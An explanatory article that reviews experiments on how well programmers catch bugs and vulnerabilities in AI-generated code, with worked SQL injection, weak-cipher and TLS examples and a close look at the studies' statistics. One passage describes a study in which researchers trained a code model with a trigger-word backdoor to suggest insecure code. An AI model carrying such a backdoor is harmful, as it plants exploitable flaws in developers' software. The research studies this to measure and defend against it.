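# Controlled studies of developers detecting bugs and vulnerabilities in AI-generated code

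## What the experiments measure

Since 2022, researchers have run experiments in which programmers write code with an AI tool, or repair or review code that one generated, and have measured how well the programmers notice flaws in the code. This matters because AI tools now write a good share of the code that companies ship, and a common safeguard against mistakes is to have a person read the code first.

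The tools are either code assistants or coding agents. A code assistant suggests or writes code while a programmer controls each step. GitHub Copilot, for example, completes code in the editor as the programmer types. A coding agent edits files, runs commands and submits changes with little step-by-step direction. Its work often arrives as a pull request, a set of proposed code changes that others review before the project merges them, so the reviewer may be the first person to look at the code.

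A bug makes a program misbehave. The program may crash, or it may run but return the wrong answer, which *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) calls a logical bug. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit, even if the program otherwise works as intended. The paper cites a 2025 survey by the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow in which 84% of developers used or planned to use AI tools, while 46% distrusted the output and only 33% trusted it. Finding a specific faulty line takes a different skill from distrusting AI output in general.

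### A flaw that passes its tests

Here is such a line, in Python. It comes from an experiment by Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*. The program should fetch the records of all students with a given major from a database, which it queries in the language SQL:

```python
mycursor.execute("SELECT * FROM STUDENTS WHERE MAJOR='" + major + "'")
```

The code builds the query by joining three strings, the middle one being whatever the user typed. If the user types `Physics`, the database receives `WHERE MAJOR='Physics'` and returns the physics students. Any ordinary test passes. If the user types `' OR '1'='1` instead, the database receives this:

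```sql
SELECT * FROM STUDENTS WHERE MAJOR='' OR '1'='1'
```

Since `'1'='1'` is true for every row, the user gets everybody's records. This is SQL injection: the attacker's text has stopped being data and become part of the command. The repair is short. The programmer leaves a placeholder in the query and hands over the value separately, so that the database never reads it as SQL:

```python
mycursor.execute("SELECT * FROM STUDENTS WHERE MAJOR=%s", (major,))
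```

The secure and vulnerable versions behave identically on non-malicious input. Nearly all the participants' programs passed the researchers' functional tests, but 26 of the 30 answers to the database task were open to injection.

*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes functional tests, which check the behaviour a task requires, from security tests, which probe the program with adversarial input. In *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026), an AI model wrote three programs for reassembling fragmented network data. All three passed the full public test suite, but 22 of 25 conclusive attacks on them succeeded, because the tests checked for correct reassembly and never required the programs to reject input. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) gave six current agents 450 programming tasks and found working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of cases, but code that was both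 working and secure in at most 25.1%. Neither experiment involved human reviewers, so the results don't show whether people detect these vulnerabilities.

### Three designs

In a **writing experiment**, some participants program with an assistant and some without, and the researchers grade what they hand in. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known example, a Stanford experiment with 33 people who had an assistant and 14 who did not. This design is right for someone deciding whether to hand out assistants, since it measures the end product, but it measures detection poorly. The end product depends on what the participant asked for, what the assistant suggested, what the participant noticed and what they could fix. Participants also see different suggestions, and some may never see a flawed one, so there is no fixed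 number of flaws from which to calculate a detection rate (the share of the flaws present that participants noticed).

An **altered-assistant experiment** is designed to supply that missing number. Researchers make the assistant suggest flawed code at chosen points and count how often the flaw survives into the participant's program. Oh and colleagues trained a code model to produce insecure lines, including the query above, whenever a request contained certain trigger words. They could then tell whether each vulnerability came from the tool or the participant had brought it in from elsewhere. Of ten developers whose altered tool completed code as they typed, eight submitted an injectable query, but only three of the eight had taken the tool's version. The other five didn't use the flawed suggestion, so their queries aren't evidence that they failed to catch it. The researchers' control is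 also incomplete, because people who paste a finished snippet from a website may never trigger the flawed suggestion. And since the researchers decide how often the assistant suggests flawed code, the results show how people treat bad suggestions, but not how often a real product makes them.

In a **review experiment**, participants receive finished code containing seeded flaws, which are bugs or vulnerabilities that the experimenters put there. The participants look for problems or decide whether to accept the code. In one example from before the spread of AI assistants, *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021), the researchers wrote a change to a program that manages employees' holidays and put a vulnerability in it. Eighty participants got a version with a SQL injection much like the one above, and 52 of them (65%) wrote a remark that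 identified it. This measures detection directly, because everyone in the group received the flawed code and the researchers could read who had pointed out the flaw.

In some experiments, participants try to repair the code instead of commenting on its flaws. A correct repair is decent evidence that the participant found the flaw, but a failed one is harder to interpret, because a person can see that a query is unsafe without knowing how to write a safe one.

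Review experiments measure detection directly, but in a somewhat artificial setting. The reviewer did not ask for the code, will never have to maintain it, and knows that someone wants it examined. A good detection rate in these experiments may therefore not carry over to programmers who accept a suggestion halfway through their own task.

### What a flaw in submitted code leaves open

In writing experiments and altered-assistant experiments, researchers therefore mostly measure detection indirectly. When they find a flaw in the submitted code, they infer that the participant failed to notice it. This inference is often reasonable, but the recordings and interviews by Oh and colleagues contain several cases where it is wrong.

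One developer in the study noticed that the altered AI tool had written a fixed encryption key into the program, which is unsafe, and tried to generate a random key instead. The attempt produced errors and time was running out, so the developer went back to the fixed key. This was graded the same as never noticing the problem, even though the developer had detected it.

Counting secure programs can also overstate how vigilant developers were. Among the ten developers who worked without a tool, only one wrote a database query that resisted injection, and that person said afterwards that it had become secure unintentionally, while they were changing the code to fix errors. In another task, eight of the ten wrote safe code to run a system command because the function they called is safe by default. None of them had considered the dangerous option.

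To learn more about whether participants noticed a mistake, researchers can interview them afterwards, though people may claim to have seen mistakes they missed. Researchers can also watch the screen recordings, as Perry and colleagues did, and label each mistake according to whether it came from the AI, the internet or the user. They still have to guess whether the participant noticed it.

### Comparing groups

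Most of these experiments compare groups, and the validity of the comparison depends on how participants were assigned to them. When access to the assistant is assigned at random, skill, experience and interest in security differ between the groups only by chance. If participants chose for themselves, the cautious ones might all decline the assistant, which would make it look worse than it is.

In a between-subjects design, each participant experiences one condition, while in a within-subjects design, each goes through several. The within-subjects design needs fewer people because each participant is compared with themselves, but earlier conditions can affect the results of later ones. Braz and colleagues used both designs. They randomly assigned participants to one of two vulnerabilities, then told them that the code contained a vulnerability and invited those who had missed it to look again.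 The experiment had no group that looked twice without a warning, so any improvement could have come from the warning or from the second look itself.

Even with random assignment, chance affects the results, and it can affect them a lot when groups are small. A 95% confidence interval measures this uncertainty. If the same experiment were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. For the 52 of 80 reviewers who found the SQL injection, the interval is roughly 54% to 75%. If 3 out of 10 people find a flaw, the interval is about 7% to 65%, which is so wide that the result gives almost no information about the true rate. Several experiments in this field have groups of about 10 people.

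Papers often report the comparison as an odds ratio, which can be misread as a ratio of probabilities. In the study by Braz and colleagues, 52 of 80 reviewers (65%) found the SQL injection, and 14 of 66 (21%) found the second vulnerability, a quantity that the code didn't check for negative values. The odds were 52 to 28 and 14 to 52, which gives an odds ratio of 6.90, with a confidence interval from 3.27 to 14.57. The paper describes this as "seven times more likely", but in the everyday sense of "likely", reviewers were about three times as likely to find the SQL injection, which is still a large difference. The same caution applies to any odds ratio for a common outcome.

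### Detection rate and false alarms

A detection rate has a weakness of its own: a reviewer can make it perfect by complaining about everything.

A false alarm occurs when a participant reports or rejects sound code as flawed, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound snippets for which this happens. Suppose two reviewers each receive 20 snippets of code, 10 with a seeded flaw and 10 sound. Reviewer A rejects all 20, for a false-alarm rate of 100%. Reviewer B rejects 8 of the flawed snippets and 2 of the sound ones, for a false-alarm rate of 20%.

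| | Flawed snippets rejected | Sound snippets rejected | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% | 10 of 20 |
| Reviewer B | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 80% | 20% | 16 of 20 |

Reviewer A has the higher detection rate, but A's verdicts carry no information, since A would have given the same ones without reading the code. Reviewer B can tell flawed code from sound code, because B's rate of flagging flawed code is 60 percentage points above B's rate of flagging sound code. For A, the difference is zero. Signal detection theory, a framework that psychologists use for such judgements, treats this ability separately from the tendency to report flaws. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) calls the ability to separate signal from noise sensitivity, and a readiness to report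 a signal whatever the evidence a liberal bias. By these definitions, A has a liberal bias and no sensitivity.

A warning, a checklist or a label that says "written by AI" could raise the detection rate by helping people see flaws or just by making them object more often. An experiment can separate these effects only if it includes sound code, but Braz and colleagues gave every participant a change with a vulnerability in it. They did require a remark to identify the actual flaw, which gives some protection against counting indiscriminate complaints as detections. In eight answers, participants who missed the unchecked quantity said they had confused it with an ordinary bug that the researchers had also planted. If the study had asked only whether to accept or reject the change, those participants could have rejected it because of the ordinary bug and been counted as finding the vulnerability.

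In a more recent experiment, *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 participants decided whether to accept a proposed revision, which was correct for some of them and incorrect for others. The paper calls accepting an incorrect revision over-compliance, which amounts to a missed flaw, and rejecting a correct one under-compliance, which amounts to a false alarm. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which is about advice in general, not code, uses "false alarm" differently. It treats correct advice as the signal, so a false alarm there means accepting wrong advice, which in code review would be a miss.

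Even good detection and false-alarm rates need careful interpretation outside the laboratory, where flawed code is probably less common than in experiments that make half the samples flawed. Suppose Reviewer B catches 80% of vulnerable pull requests and wrongly rejects 20% of sound ones. If 5 of 100 pull requests contain a vulnerability, B catches 4 of them but also rejects 19 of the 95 sound ones. Fewer than one in five of B's rejections is then justified, and colleagues may well start to ignore them.

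### Overconfidence

Some experiments also ask participants how correct or secure they think their own code is. Overconfidence is believing that code is more correct or secure than it was measured to be, so establishing it requires measuring both the belief and the code.

Group averages can hide some programmers' overconfidence when others underestimate their own code, so it is better to compare each person's belief with the grade of that person's code. Suppose ten programmers finish a task and eight call their code secure, but graders find that only three of the eight are right. If the other two programmers' code is also insecure, 80% of the programs are believed to be secure but only 30% are, a gap of 50 percentage points. If those two wrote secure code, the gap falls to 30 points, although the same five people are still wrong about their code.

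In questionnaires, participants tend to rate how much they agree that their code is secure, rather than answer yes or no. An average rating of 4 out of 5 can't be compared directly with a finding that 30% of the programs were secure. Researchers can still compare groups. If people with an assistant rate their code as more secure than people without one do, but graders find it less secure, the assistant has increased confidence in the code's security while making the code less secure.

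Asking programmers whether they think their code is secure also partly makes up for measuring detection indirectly. A programmer who submits an injectable query but calls it insecure has noticed a problem, whatever their reason for leaving it in, while one who calls it secure most likely missed the flaw or saw the line without recognizing it as a flaw.

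## The Stanford experiment on security and confidence

Perry and colleagues posted their paper in November 2022, when code assistants were still new, and revised it in December 2023. In their experiment, people with an assistant wrote secure code less often than people without one on four of five tasks, but rated their own code as more secure on all five. Several of the numbers behind this pattern come from one or two people, and the experiment only partly supports the conclusion many readers drew, that AI tools make programmers overconfident.

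### Participants and tasks

Perry and colleagues recruited 54 people through mailing lists and word of mouth. Most were students at two large US universities, and a few were professionals from four companies. Each received a $30 gift card for up to two hours of work. The researchers randomly assigned about two people to the assistant group for every one in the control group, because they wanted plenty of data on how people use an assistant. After they excluded participants who quit or failed a screening question about reading a simple loop, 33 people remained in the assistant group and 14 in the control group. Two thirds of these 47 were undergraduates, and 62% had programmed for five years or less.

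The assistant ran on OpenAI's codex-davinci-002 model. Participants typed a request into a panel beside their code, read the reply and copied whatever they wanted to keep. They could also change the reply's length and its temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is and that started at zero. Both groups could search the web. The researchers told everyone at the start that the programming problems were security-related.

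The five tasks came in random order:

- encrypt and decrypt a string with a given key, in Python
- sign a message with a given key, in Python
- open a file, but only if it lies inside the folder `/safedir`, in Python
- add a student's name and age to an SQL table, in JavaScript
- turn an integer such as 7000000 into the string "7,000,000", in C

A sixth task asked participants to display a user's text in a browser. The researchers dropped it because the wording was so vague that many people just opened a pop-up box.

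Two of the researchers read every solution, listed the mistakes and ranked them by severity. When they disagreed, a third joined and the majority decided. Each answer got one grade for correctness and another for security. The security grades were mainly "secure", "partially secure" and "insecure", defined separately for each task. Blank answers and code that wouldn't run went into a separate category.

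### What a secure answer needs

The encryption task shows how a working answer can fall short. Secure encryption has to make the text unreadable to anyone without the key, and it also has to let the recipient detect whether somebody altered the encrypted text on the way. With PyCryptodome, a common Python library, an answer could look like this:

```python
def encrypt(text, key):
    cipher = AES.new(key, AES.MODE_EAX)
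    ciphertext, tag = cipher.encrypt_and_digest(text.encode())
    return cipher.nonce, ciphertext, tag

def decrypt(nonce, ciphertext, tag, key):
    cipher = AES.new(key, AES.MODE_EAX, nonce=nonce)
    return cipher.decrypt_and_verify(ciphertext, tag).decode()
```

AES is a standard cipher that scrambles the text. The nonce is a random value, new for each message, that makes the same text encrypt differently each time. The tag is a short code computed from the encrypted text and the key. `decrypt` recomputes the tag and raises an error if the two tags don't match, so the recipient can detect tampering.

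The assistant often produced something much weaker. In lecture slides about the experiment, Perry and colleagues show its reply to a prompt that repeated the wording of the task. The central line is this one:

```python
encrypted_string += chr(ord(string[i]) ^ ord(key[i % len(key)]))
```

The code combines each character of the text with a character of the key using an operation called XOR, repeating the key as needed. Applying XOR again with the same key restores the text, so a programmer who encrypts and decrypts a string will find that the result matches the original. But an attacker who can guess a stretch of the original text can XOR it with the encrypted version to recover the key. The researchers graded trivial ciphers as insecure.

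Participant 1010 came closer. The assistant wrote this person a function that used AES in the same mode as above but returned the encrypted text without the tag. The participant concluded that the tag wasn't needed and submitted the code, which the graders called partially secure. Participant 1010 had taken a security class and programmed for 48 years, longer than anyone else in the experiment.

In the assistant group, 17 of 33 people (52%) submitted insecure encryption, compared with 2 of 14 (14%) in the control group. Perry and colleagues report a p-value of 0.017, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if the assistant made no difference. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when this probability is below 0.05. The gap in correctness was smaller, as 67% of the assistant group and 79% of the control group wrote encryption that worked.

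### Results on the five tasks

The table shows the share of each group whose answers the graders rated secure or insecure. The remaining answers were partially secure, or the researchers could not grade them.

| Task | Secure (assistant / control) | Insecure (assistant / control) | Difference reported as significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 21% / 43% | 52% / 14% | insecure answers, p = 0.017 |
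| Signing | 3% / 21% | 0% / 0% | secure answers, p = 0.039 |
| Restricted folder | 12% / 29% | 73% / 50% | mishandled links, p = 0.019 |
| SQL | 36% / 50% | 36% / 21% | injectable queries, p = 0.041 (doubtful) |
| String in C | 21% / 14% | 33% / 43% | integer overflows only |

A digital signature proves that a message came from the holder of a key. The method in the signing task uses a new secret number for every signature, and an attacker who can predict that number can work out the key. The assistant tended to choose a library with an unsafe source of random numbers, although the library's documentation warns about security. Participant 1008, who had programmed for 44 years, got code that used such a library from the assistant, added a missing import, wrote tests for correctness and submitted the code once it passed. The evidence for a difference between the groups is weak, though, because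 only one of the 33 participants with the assistant and three of the 14 without it gave secure answers. Fisher's exact test, which suits counts this small better than the paper's chi-squared test, gives a p-value of about 0.07.

For the folder task, the assistant's code often checked only whether the path began with `/safedir`. The path `/safedir/../secrets.txt` passes that check, but `..` means "go up one folder", so the program opens a file outside `/safedir`. A symbolic link, a file that points to another location, also gets around the check. A secure program works out where the path leads before checking it. Participants who did this either knew it already or found it on the web, and Perry and colleagues suspect that people with an assistant searched the web less. On the signing task, according to their slides, the control participants looked at library documentation while people with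 the assistant relied on its answer.

The SQL result is weaker than it looks in the paper. According to the text, 7% of the control group, or one person, wrote queries open to injection. The final table has 21%, or three people, which fits the paper's regression analysis. A chi-squared test gives the reported p-value of 0.041 with one person but about 0.3 with three. An earlier version of the table also had 7%, so the figure in the text is probably left over from that version.

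The difference did not hold in the C task, where the assistant group did slightly better. But that group made significantly more integer overflow mistakes, where a calculation produces a number too large for the space set aside to store it. The assistant was bad at C and often answered in JavaScript or Go, and nobody copied its output for this task straight into the editor. The exception fits the general explanation, because the assistant could do less harm when people couldn't use its suggestions. Perry and colleagues note that a concurrent experiment by Sandoval and colleagues, which used only C, was also inconclusive. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) reports that security bugs increased by only 10% in that experiment.

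Perry and colleagues also ran a regression for each task to estimate the assistant's effect while controlling for student status, years of programming and whether the person had taken a security class. Because testing many differences makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance, they corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, the assistant's effect wasn't significant on any task. Encryption came closest, with a p-value of 0.018 against a corrected threshold of 0.01. For all tasks together, the p-value was 0.056. The pooled estimate is still sizeable. It implies that access to the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure answer, about the same effect as never having taken a security class. But with 14 people in the control group, the experiment can't estimate the effect precisely.

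Screen recordings show that most mistakes in the assistant group involved the assistant. Of the 12 people in that group who submitted a query vulnerable to injection, 10 got the flaw at least partly from the assistant. The same was true of 12 of the 14 who used a trivial cipher. These people had the flawed code in front of them and kept it, which is the closest the experiment comes to observing failed detection.

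### Confidence and trust

For each task, participants rated how much they agreed with the statement "I think I solved this task securely" and gave a similar rating for correctness. People in the assistant group also rated the statement "I trusted the AI to produce secure code".

On every task, the assistant group's average belief that its code was secure was higher than the control group's. Perry and colleagues also compared only the people whose answers were insecure. On the encryption task, the average rating was 3.5 for those with the assistant and 2.0 for those without it. If the scale ran from 1 to 5, as is usual, 3.5 is halfway between neutral and agreement, so the people with the assistant were far from certain. If "insecure" means the same here as in the table of grades, the control group's 2.0 is the average of only two people's ratings. The paper reports no significance test for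 the ratings.

Beliefs about correctness followed a similar pattern. On every task except the restricted folder, participants who wrote incorrect code with the assistant rated their code as more correct than the control group rated theirs.

Within the assistant group, people with secure answers trusted the assistant less than people with insecure answers, again on every task. On the folder task, average trust was 1.5 among those with secure answers and 4.0 among those with insecure ones. On the signing task, the figures were 1.0 and 3.53, but the 1.0 is one person's rating, because only one person in the assistant group signed the message securely.

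Participants rated their trust in the assistant after they had done the work, so some may have reported low trust because they had caught it making a mistake. Distrust may also have protected people by making them check more. People who already knew how to handle file paths would have both distrusted a bad answer and written a good one. It isn't possible to tell from the data which of these explanations is right.

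Some participants explained why they trusted the AI assistant. One, who was weak in JavaScript, trusted it to know more. Another took the use of library functions as a good sign, although several of the vulnerabilities came from such calls. Participant 1040 couldn't remember whether a key had to be a prime number and said "I'll trust my AI for now", planning to test it later.

### Prompts and edits

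Participants sent the assistant an average of 4.6 prompts per task. Many reworded a failed request or added their own code to it, such as the first line of the function they wanted. Perry and colleagues found that people who put more work into their prompts were more likely to produce secure code. Reusing the assistant's previous output as the next prompt was less common among the secure answers. On the signing task, Participant 1036 repeatedly fed the assistant its own replies and never questioned the library it had chosen.

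The clearest difference was between participants who changed the temperature setting and those who left it at zero. On the encryption task, 20% of those who changed it submitted insecure code, compared with 70% of those who didn't. On the SQL task, the figures were 20% and 47%. At zero, the model gives nearly the same reply each time it gets the same prompt, so a higher setting lets people see alternatives, some of which may be safer. But participants chose whether to change the setting, and about half never did. The researchers accept that people comfortable with programming tools may both experiment with settings and write better code.

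The editing results are just as hard to interpret. The researchers compared each final answer with the most similar code the assistant had offered, and found that 87% of the secure answers differed substantially from it. They suggest that users may need to make informed changes to get a secure solution. But this measure would also count an answer as heavily edited if the programmer had ignored the assistant and written the function alone.

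On some tasks, people without security experience copied the assistant's output into their editor more often than people with it. They copied 25.3% of its SQL outputs, compared with 6.7% for the experienced group. On the encryption task, the shares were 22.4% and 9.2%. The two groups hardly differed on the signing and folder tasks.

### From higher ratings to overconfidence

*Generated Code Generates Overconfident Coders*, a summary on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, makes the causal claim in its headline that the tool "encourages programmers to write buggy code". Participants were randomly assigned to work with or without the assistant, which supports a causal reading of differences between the whole groups, both in the security of the code and in the ratings. The results on belief went in the same direction for all five tasks, but the same 47 people did all five, so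 the tasks are much weaker evidence than five separate experiments would be.

The comparison among people with insecure answers lacks this protection, because nobody assigned participants to write insecure code. Suppose the assistant leads ten capable, self-assured programmers to submit a weak cipher that they would otherwise have avoided. The average confidence of people with insecure answers then rises, although no individual has become more confident. The gap between 3.5 and 2.0 could arise in this way. It could also mean that people recognize a toy cipher when they write it themselves but not when an assistant gives it to them. That would be an important finding, but showing it would require more than two people in the control group.

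The small size of the control group is a problem because one person there changes a result by seven percentage points, although the statistical tests do allow for unequal group sizes. Random assignment also left some differences between the groups. The median participant had programmed for four years in the assistant group and six in the control group, though about 30% of each group had taken a security class. Some participants also quit the experiment. If struggling participants were more likely to quit when they had no assistant, the remaining control group would look better than it should.

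The participants wrote five short functions, and 40 of the 47 were students. SC Media's *Code-generating AI-based apps contain more security flaws* nevertheless presented the result as one about apps and software developers. Six of the seven non-students were in the assistant group, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about how professionals perform with an assistant compared with without one. However, the mistakes of participants 1008 and 1010 show that long experience doesn't always prevent mistakes.

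The interface could have biased the results in either direction. Copying code from a separate panel takes more deliberate effort than accepting a completion in the editor, which may give people more time to look at it. But participants had at most two hours to learn where this tool tended to fail, while regular users of an assistant have months.

The model, codex-davinci-002, is now outdated. OpenAI has since reused the name Codex for quite different products, such as the vulnerability scanner described in *Codex Security now in research preview*. The rate at which the old model suggested flawed code is therefore little evidence about current systems, even if the agents in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* still wrote a lot of insecure code. New experiments are needed to find out how much confidence people place in newer tools and how much of it is deserved.

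Participants were not asked to find flaws, and readers can't tell from the published averages how many people submitted insecure code and called it secure.

Perry and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They write that professional developers may know more about security and have stronger reasons to test their code, and that the assistant's position on the screen and its response time may have affected the results. They also say that detecting subtler effects, such as that of a participant's native language, would need a larger sample. Srivastava told TechCrunch, in *Code-generating AI can introduce security vulnerabilities, study finds*, that the findings were not a complete condemnation of such tools, partly because the participants lacked security expertise that might have helped them spot the vulnerabilities. In their slides, Perry and colleagues propose that future work include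 more software developers and test which interface features matter.

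## Security experiments with small or mixed effects

Other researchers who compared programmers with and without an ordinary assistant mostly found smaller differences in security than Perry and colleagues did, or no statistically significant difference. In one of these experiments, many participants who worked without an assistant also overestimated how secure their code was.

### A linked list in C

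*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) had students write a shopping list program in C, where programmers manage memory themselves and a small mistake can let an attacker crash the program or overwrite its data. Participants had two weeks to write 11 functions, such as adding, removing and swapping items. The researchers randomly assigned the 105 people who signed up to work with or without an AI assistant, and 58 handed in code, 29 from each group. The assistant ran on OpenAI's code-cushman-001 and, like GitHub Copilot, showed a suggestion in grey when the user paused while typing.

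One common mistake concerned the name of an item. The first of these lines is unsafe and the second is safe:

```c
new_node->item_name = item_name;
new_node->item_name = strdup(item_name);
```

The first line stores only the address of the name in memory. If another part of the program later frees that memory, the list still points to it, and the program may read whatever has replaced the name. Programmers call this a use-after-free. The second line makes a separate copy of the name. A test that adds an item and immediately prints it passes with either line.

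Automated tools missed too many bugs in this code and raised too many false alarms, so three of the researchers spent 22 hours reading every submission together, without knowing which group it came from. They matched each flaw to the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of types of software flaw, and called it severe if its type, or one that it leads to, was among the catalogue's 25 most dangerous. They divided the number of flaws in each person's code by its number of lines, leaving out functions that didn't compile.

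The assistant group had fewer flaws per line on every version of this measure. It averaged 22% fewer severe flaws per line in functions that passed the basic tests.

### What the 10% bound excludes

The number people usually cite from this experiment, 10%, is the largest increase in flaws that Sandoval and colleagues would tolerate. If the control group wrote 10 severe flaws per 100 lines, for example, the assistant group could write at most 11. They used this limit in a non-inferiority test, a method medical researchers use to check that a treatment's side effects are not unacceptably worse than the alternative's. For functions that compiled, the data ruled out an increase of more than 10% (p = 0.04).

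So 10% is an upper limit, and the measured rate was lower with the assistant. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* presents this limit as a measured result by saying the assistant caused 10% more security bugs.

The result fell just short of statistical significance for functions that passed the basic tests (p = 0.06), which teams are more likely to ship than functions that failed. An increase of 5% also remains possible. The 10% margin is a judgement, as Sandoval and colleagues acknowledge, and applies only to flaws per line.

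That last restriction matters because people with the assistant wrote more code. They produced 204 functions that compiled, with 451 severe flaws, while the control group produced 139, with 290 severe flaws. The assistant group had 6% more severe flaws per function (2.21 against 2.09) but 56% more in total. A company whose programmers write more code with an assistant could therefore end up with more vulnerabilities even if the rate per line stays the same.

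Sandoval and colleagues also traced the flaws in the assistant group to their source. They logged each accepted suggestion and compared the final code with these suggestions. Of 564 flaws, 63% were in code that the participants had written themselves, 16% in unchanged suggestions and 20% in suggestions that participants had modified. Since the participants had written 60% of the lines, their own code and the assistant's contained flaws at about the same rate.

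It is harder to tell from these logs what people noticed. In the assistant group, 24 participants had the use-after-free flaw, and in 17 cases it first appeared in a suggestion. One of these participants received 69 suggestions containing the flaw and accepted only five. Four copies of the flaw remained in this person's final program, and people ignore completions for many reasons, so the low acceptance rate isn't clear evidence of vigilance. Others edited a suggestion, for example by renaming a variable, without removing its bug. The exit questionnaire asked about participants' backgrounds rather than their confidence in their code, so the experiment can't show whether they were overconfident.

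Sandoval (2026), in *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?*, still considers the assistant "basically security-neutral" in this task. He points out that both groups wrote plenty of bugs, so code written with the assistant isn't safe just because it is no worse than the control group's. He also thinks that using C may have hidden a difference between the groups, because people make so many mistakes in it with or without help. The most common flaw in the experiment was a missing null pointer check, which participants in both groups often forgot. He thinks the result could be different for a web application, where the main dangers are injection and faulty login checks.

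### Copilot on an easier and a harder problem

*A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (Asare, Asokan and Nagappan, 2023) reports that Copilot helped on the harder of two problems. The 25 participants, 23 of them students, wrote C and knew that their code should be secure. Each person solved one problem with Copilot and one without it, with an hour for each. One problem was a function that signs a user in, and the other was a function that carries out transactions listed in a file.

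Two people checked every solution against a list of possible vulnerabilities, 11 for the sign-in problem and 12 for the transaction problem. The security score was the percentage of listed vulnerabilities that the solution avoided. Asare and colleagues counted only solutions that compiled and passed a basic test.

| Problem | Median score (Copilot / none) | Mean score (Copilot / none) | p-value |
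|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | 81.8 / 81.8 | 77.3 / 80.9 | 0.44 |
| Transactions | 54.2 / 41.7 | 56.7 / 50.0 | 0.36 |

Later papers cite the benefit on harder problems as a finding, but the evidence for it is thin. The medians differ by 1.5 vulnerabilities out of 12, based on ten solutions with Copilot and eight without, and a gap this large would often arise by chance. Asare and colleagues also realized only after the experiment had begun that one problem was much harder, and the two problems differ in other ways that could explain the result. In the transaction problem, SQL injection affected nine of the ten solutions with Copilot and seven of the eight without.

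Asare and colleagues suggest that people struggling with the harder problem settled for any solution rather than a secure one, while Copilot's suggestions stayed just as secure. Participants did edit a slightly smaller share of the suggestions they accepted on that problem (17%, versus 22% on the easier one). If this explanation is right, Copilot helped without making anyone better at detecting flaws.

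Participants rated the security of their solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 58% of cases. On the harder problem, participants without Copilot were generally less confident. Their scores were also lower, so some of that doubt was justified.

### Security APIs and confidence without an assistant

A newer experiment provides clearer evidence about confidence. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) hired 44 freelance developers with at least a year of Java experience to write code for two security APIs. An API is the set of functions through which a program uses a library or an online service. Each developer did one task with Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and the other without AI tools. For each task, 22 developers had Copilot and 22 did not. The researchers varied the order of the tasks and told participants that their code would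 be evaluated for security. Participants had two hours in total and could search the web.

The first task used JSSE, Java's standard library for encrypted connections. Participants had to connect a program securely to a server. The server identifies itself with a certificate, and the program has to check two things: that a trusted authority issued the certificate, and that the certificate names the server the program meant to reach. JSSE makes the first check by default, but the programmer has to turn on the second:

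```java
SSLSocket socket = (SSLSocket) factory.createSocket(host, port);
SSLParameters params = socket.getSSLParameters();
params.setEndpointIdentificationAlgorithm("HTTPS");
socket.setSSLParameters(params);
```

With the first line alone, the program can connect and exchange encrypted data, so it appears to work. But without the other three lines, an attacker who can intercept the connection and has a valid certificate for a different site can pose as the server and read what the program sends.

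The second task used Google OAuth, which lets users give an application access to their Google data without sharing their password. Participants wrote the authorization step for a desktop program that counts the unread messages in a Gmail inbox.

Copilot made people faster and, on the harder OAuth task, much more likely to produce working code. Everyone produced a working JSSE program, taking 14 minutes on average with Copilot and 26 without it. On the OAuth task, 20 of 22 people succeeded with Copilot, compared with 10 of 22 without it.

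None of the programs that the researchers analysed for security was fully secure. Mousavi and colleagues didn't combine the flaws into a single score, but counted each kind of misuse. These are the counts for the JSSE task:

| JSSE misuse | With Copilot | Without Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated or unspecified protocol version | 18 of 22 | 19 of 22 |
| Program accepts any certificate | 1 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
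| No check of the server's name | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 |

For OAuth, every program analysed failed to authenticate Google's server. Every program also omitted the state parameter, a random value that ties the reply to the user's own request, and PKCE, which proves that the program collecting the authorization is the one that asked for it. Participants also kept the application's secret credentials in the code or in unencrypted files. Two people without Copilot, and nobody with it, sent data over an unencrypted connection.

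Mousavi and colleagues also asked the developers, once they had finished a task, how far they agreed on a five-point scale that their solution was secure. Converting the published percentages into people gives these counts:

| Task and condition | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSSE with Copilot | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JSSE without Copilot | 17 | 2 | 3 |
| OAuth with Copilot | 17 | 3 | 2 |
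| OAuth without Copilot | 14 | 3 | 5 |

Over the two tasks, people called their code secure 31 times out of 44 with Copilot and 31 times out of 44 without it.

This is better evidence of overconfidence than the averages Perry and colleagues published, because readers can count the people who were wrong. Every JSSE program omitted the check of the server's name, so all 17 people who wrote theirs without Copilot and called it secure were overconfident. On the OAuth task, 14 people without Copilot said their solution was secure, but only 10 had produced fully working code. Developers can be overconfident without AI help, so an experiment that measured confidence only among people with an assistant could lead readers to blame the tool for a problem those people already had.

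Some participants who agreed may have meant that their code was reasonably secure, while the researchers counted any misuse as a failure. Participants who worked without Copilot on one task used it on the other, so the results are weak evidence about developers who never use an assistant.

Only seven participants mentioned security in a prompt to Copilot, and five of them had copied the words from the task description. One of the other two asked for a security review of working OAuth code and received advice about encrypting stored credentials, but left the task without acting on it. The other asked Copilot to double-check a JSSE program that accepted any certificate, and Copilot fixed that flaw.

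Mousavi and colleagues later asked Copilot for a security review in 38 saved chats. Copilot corrected the protocol version in 13 of 14 cases and added the missing check of the server's name in 42%. It did not address the missing server authentication, state parameter or PKCE in the OAuth programs.

### Why a non-significant difference leaves the question open

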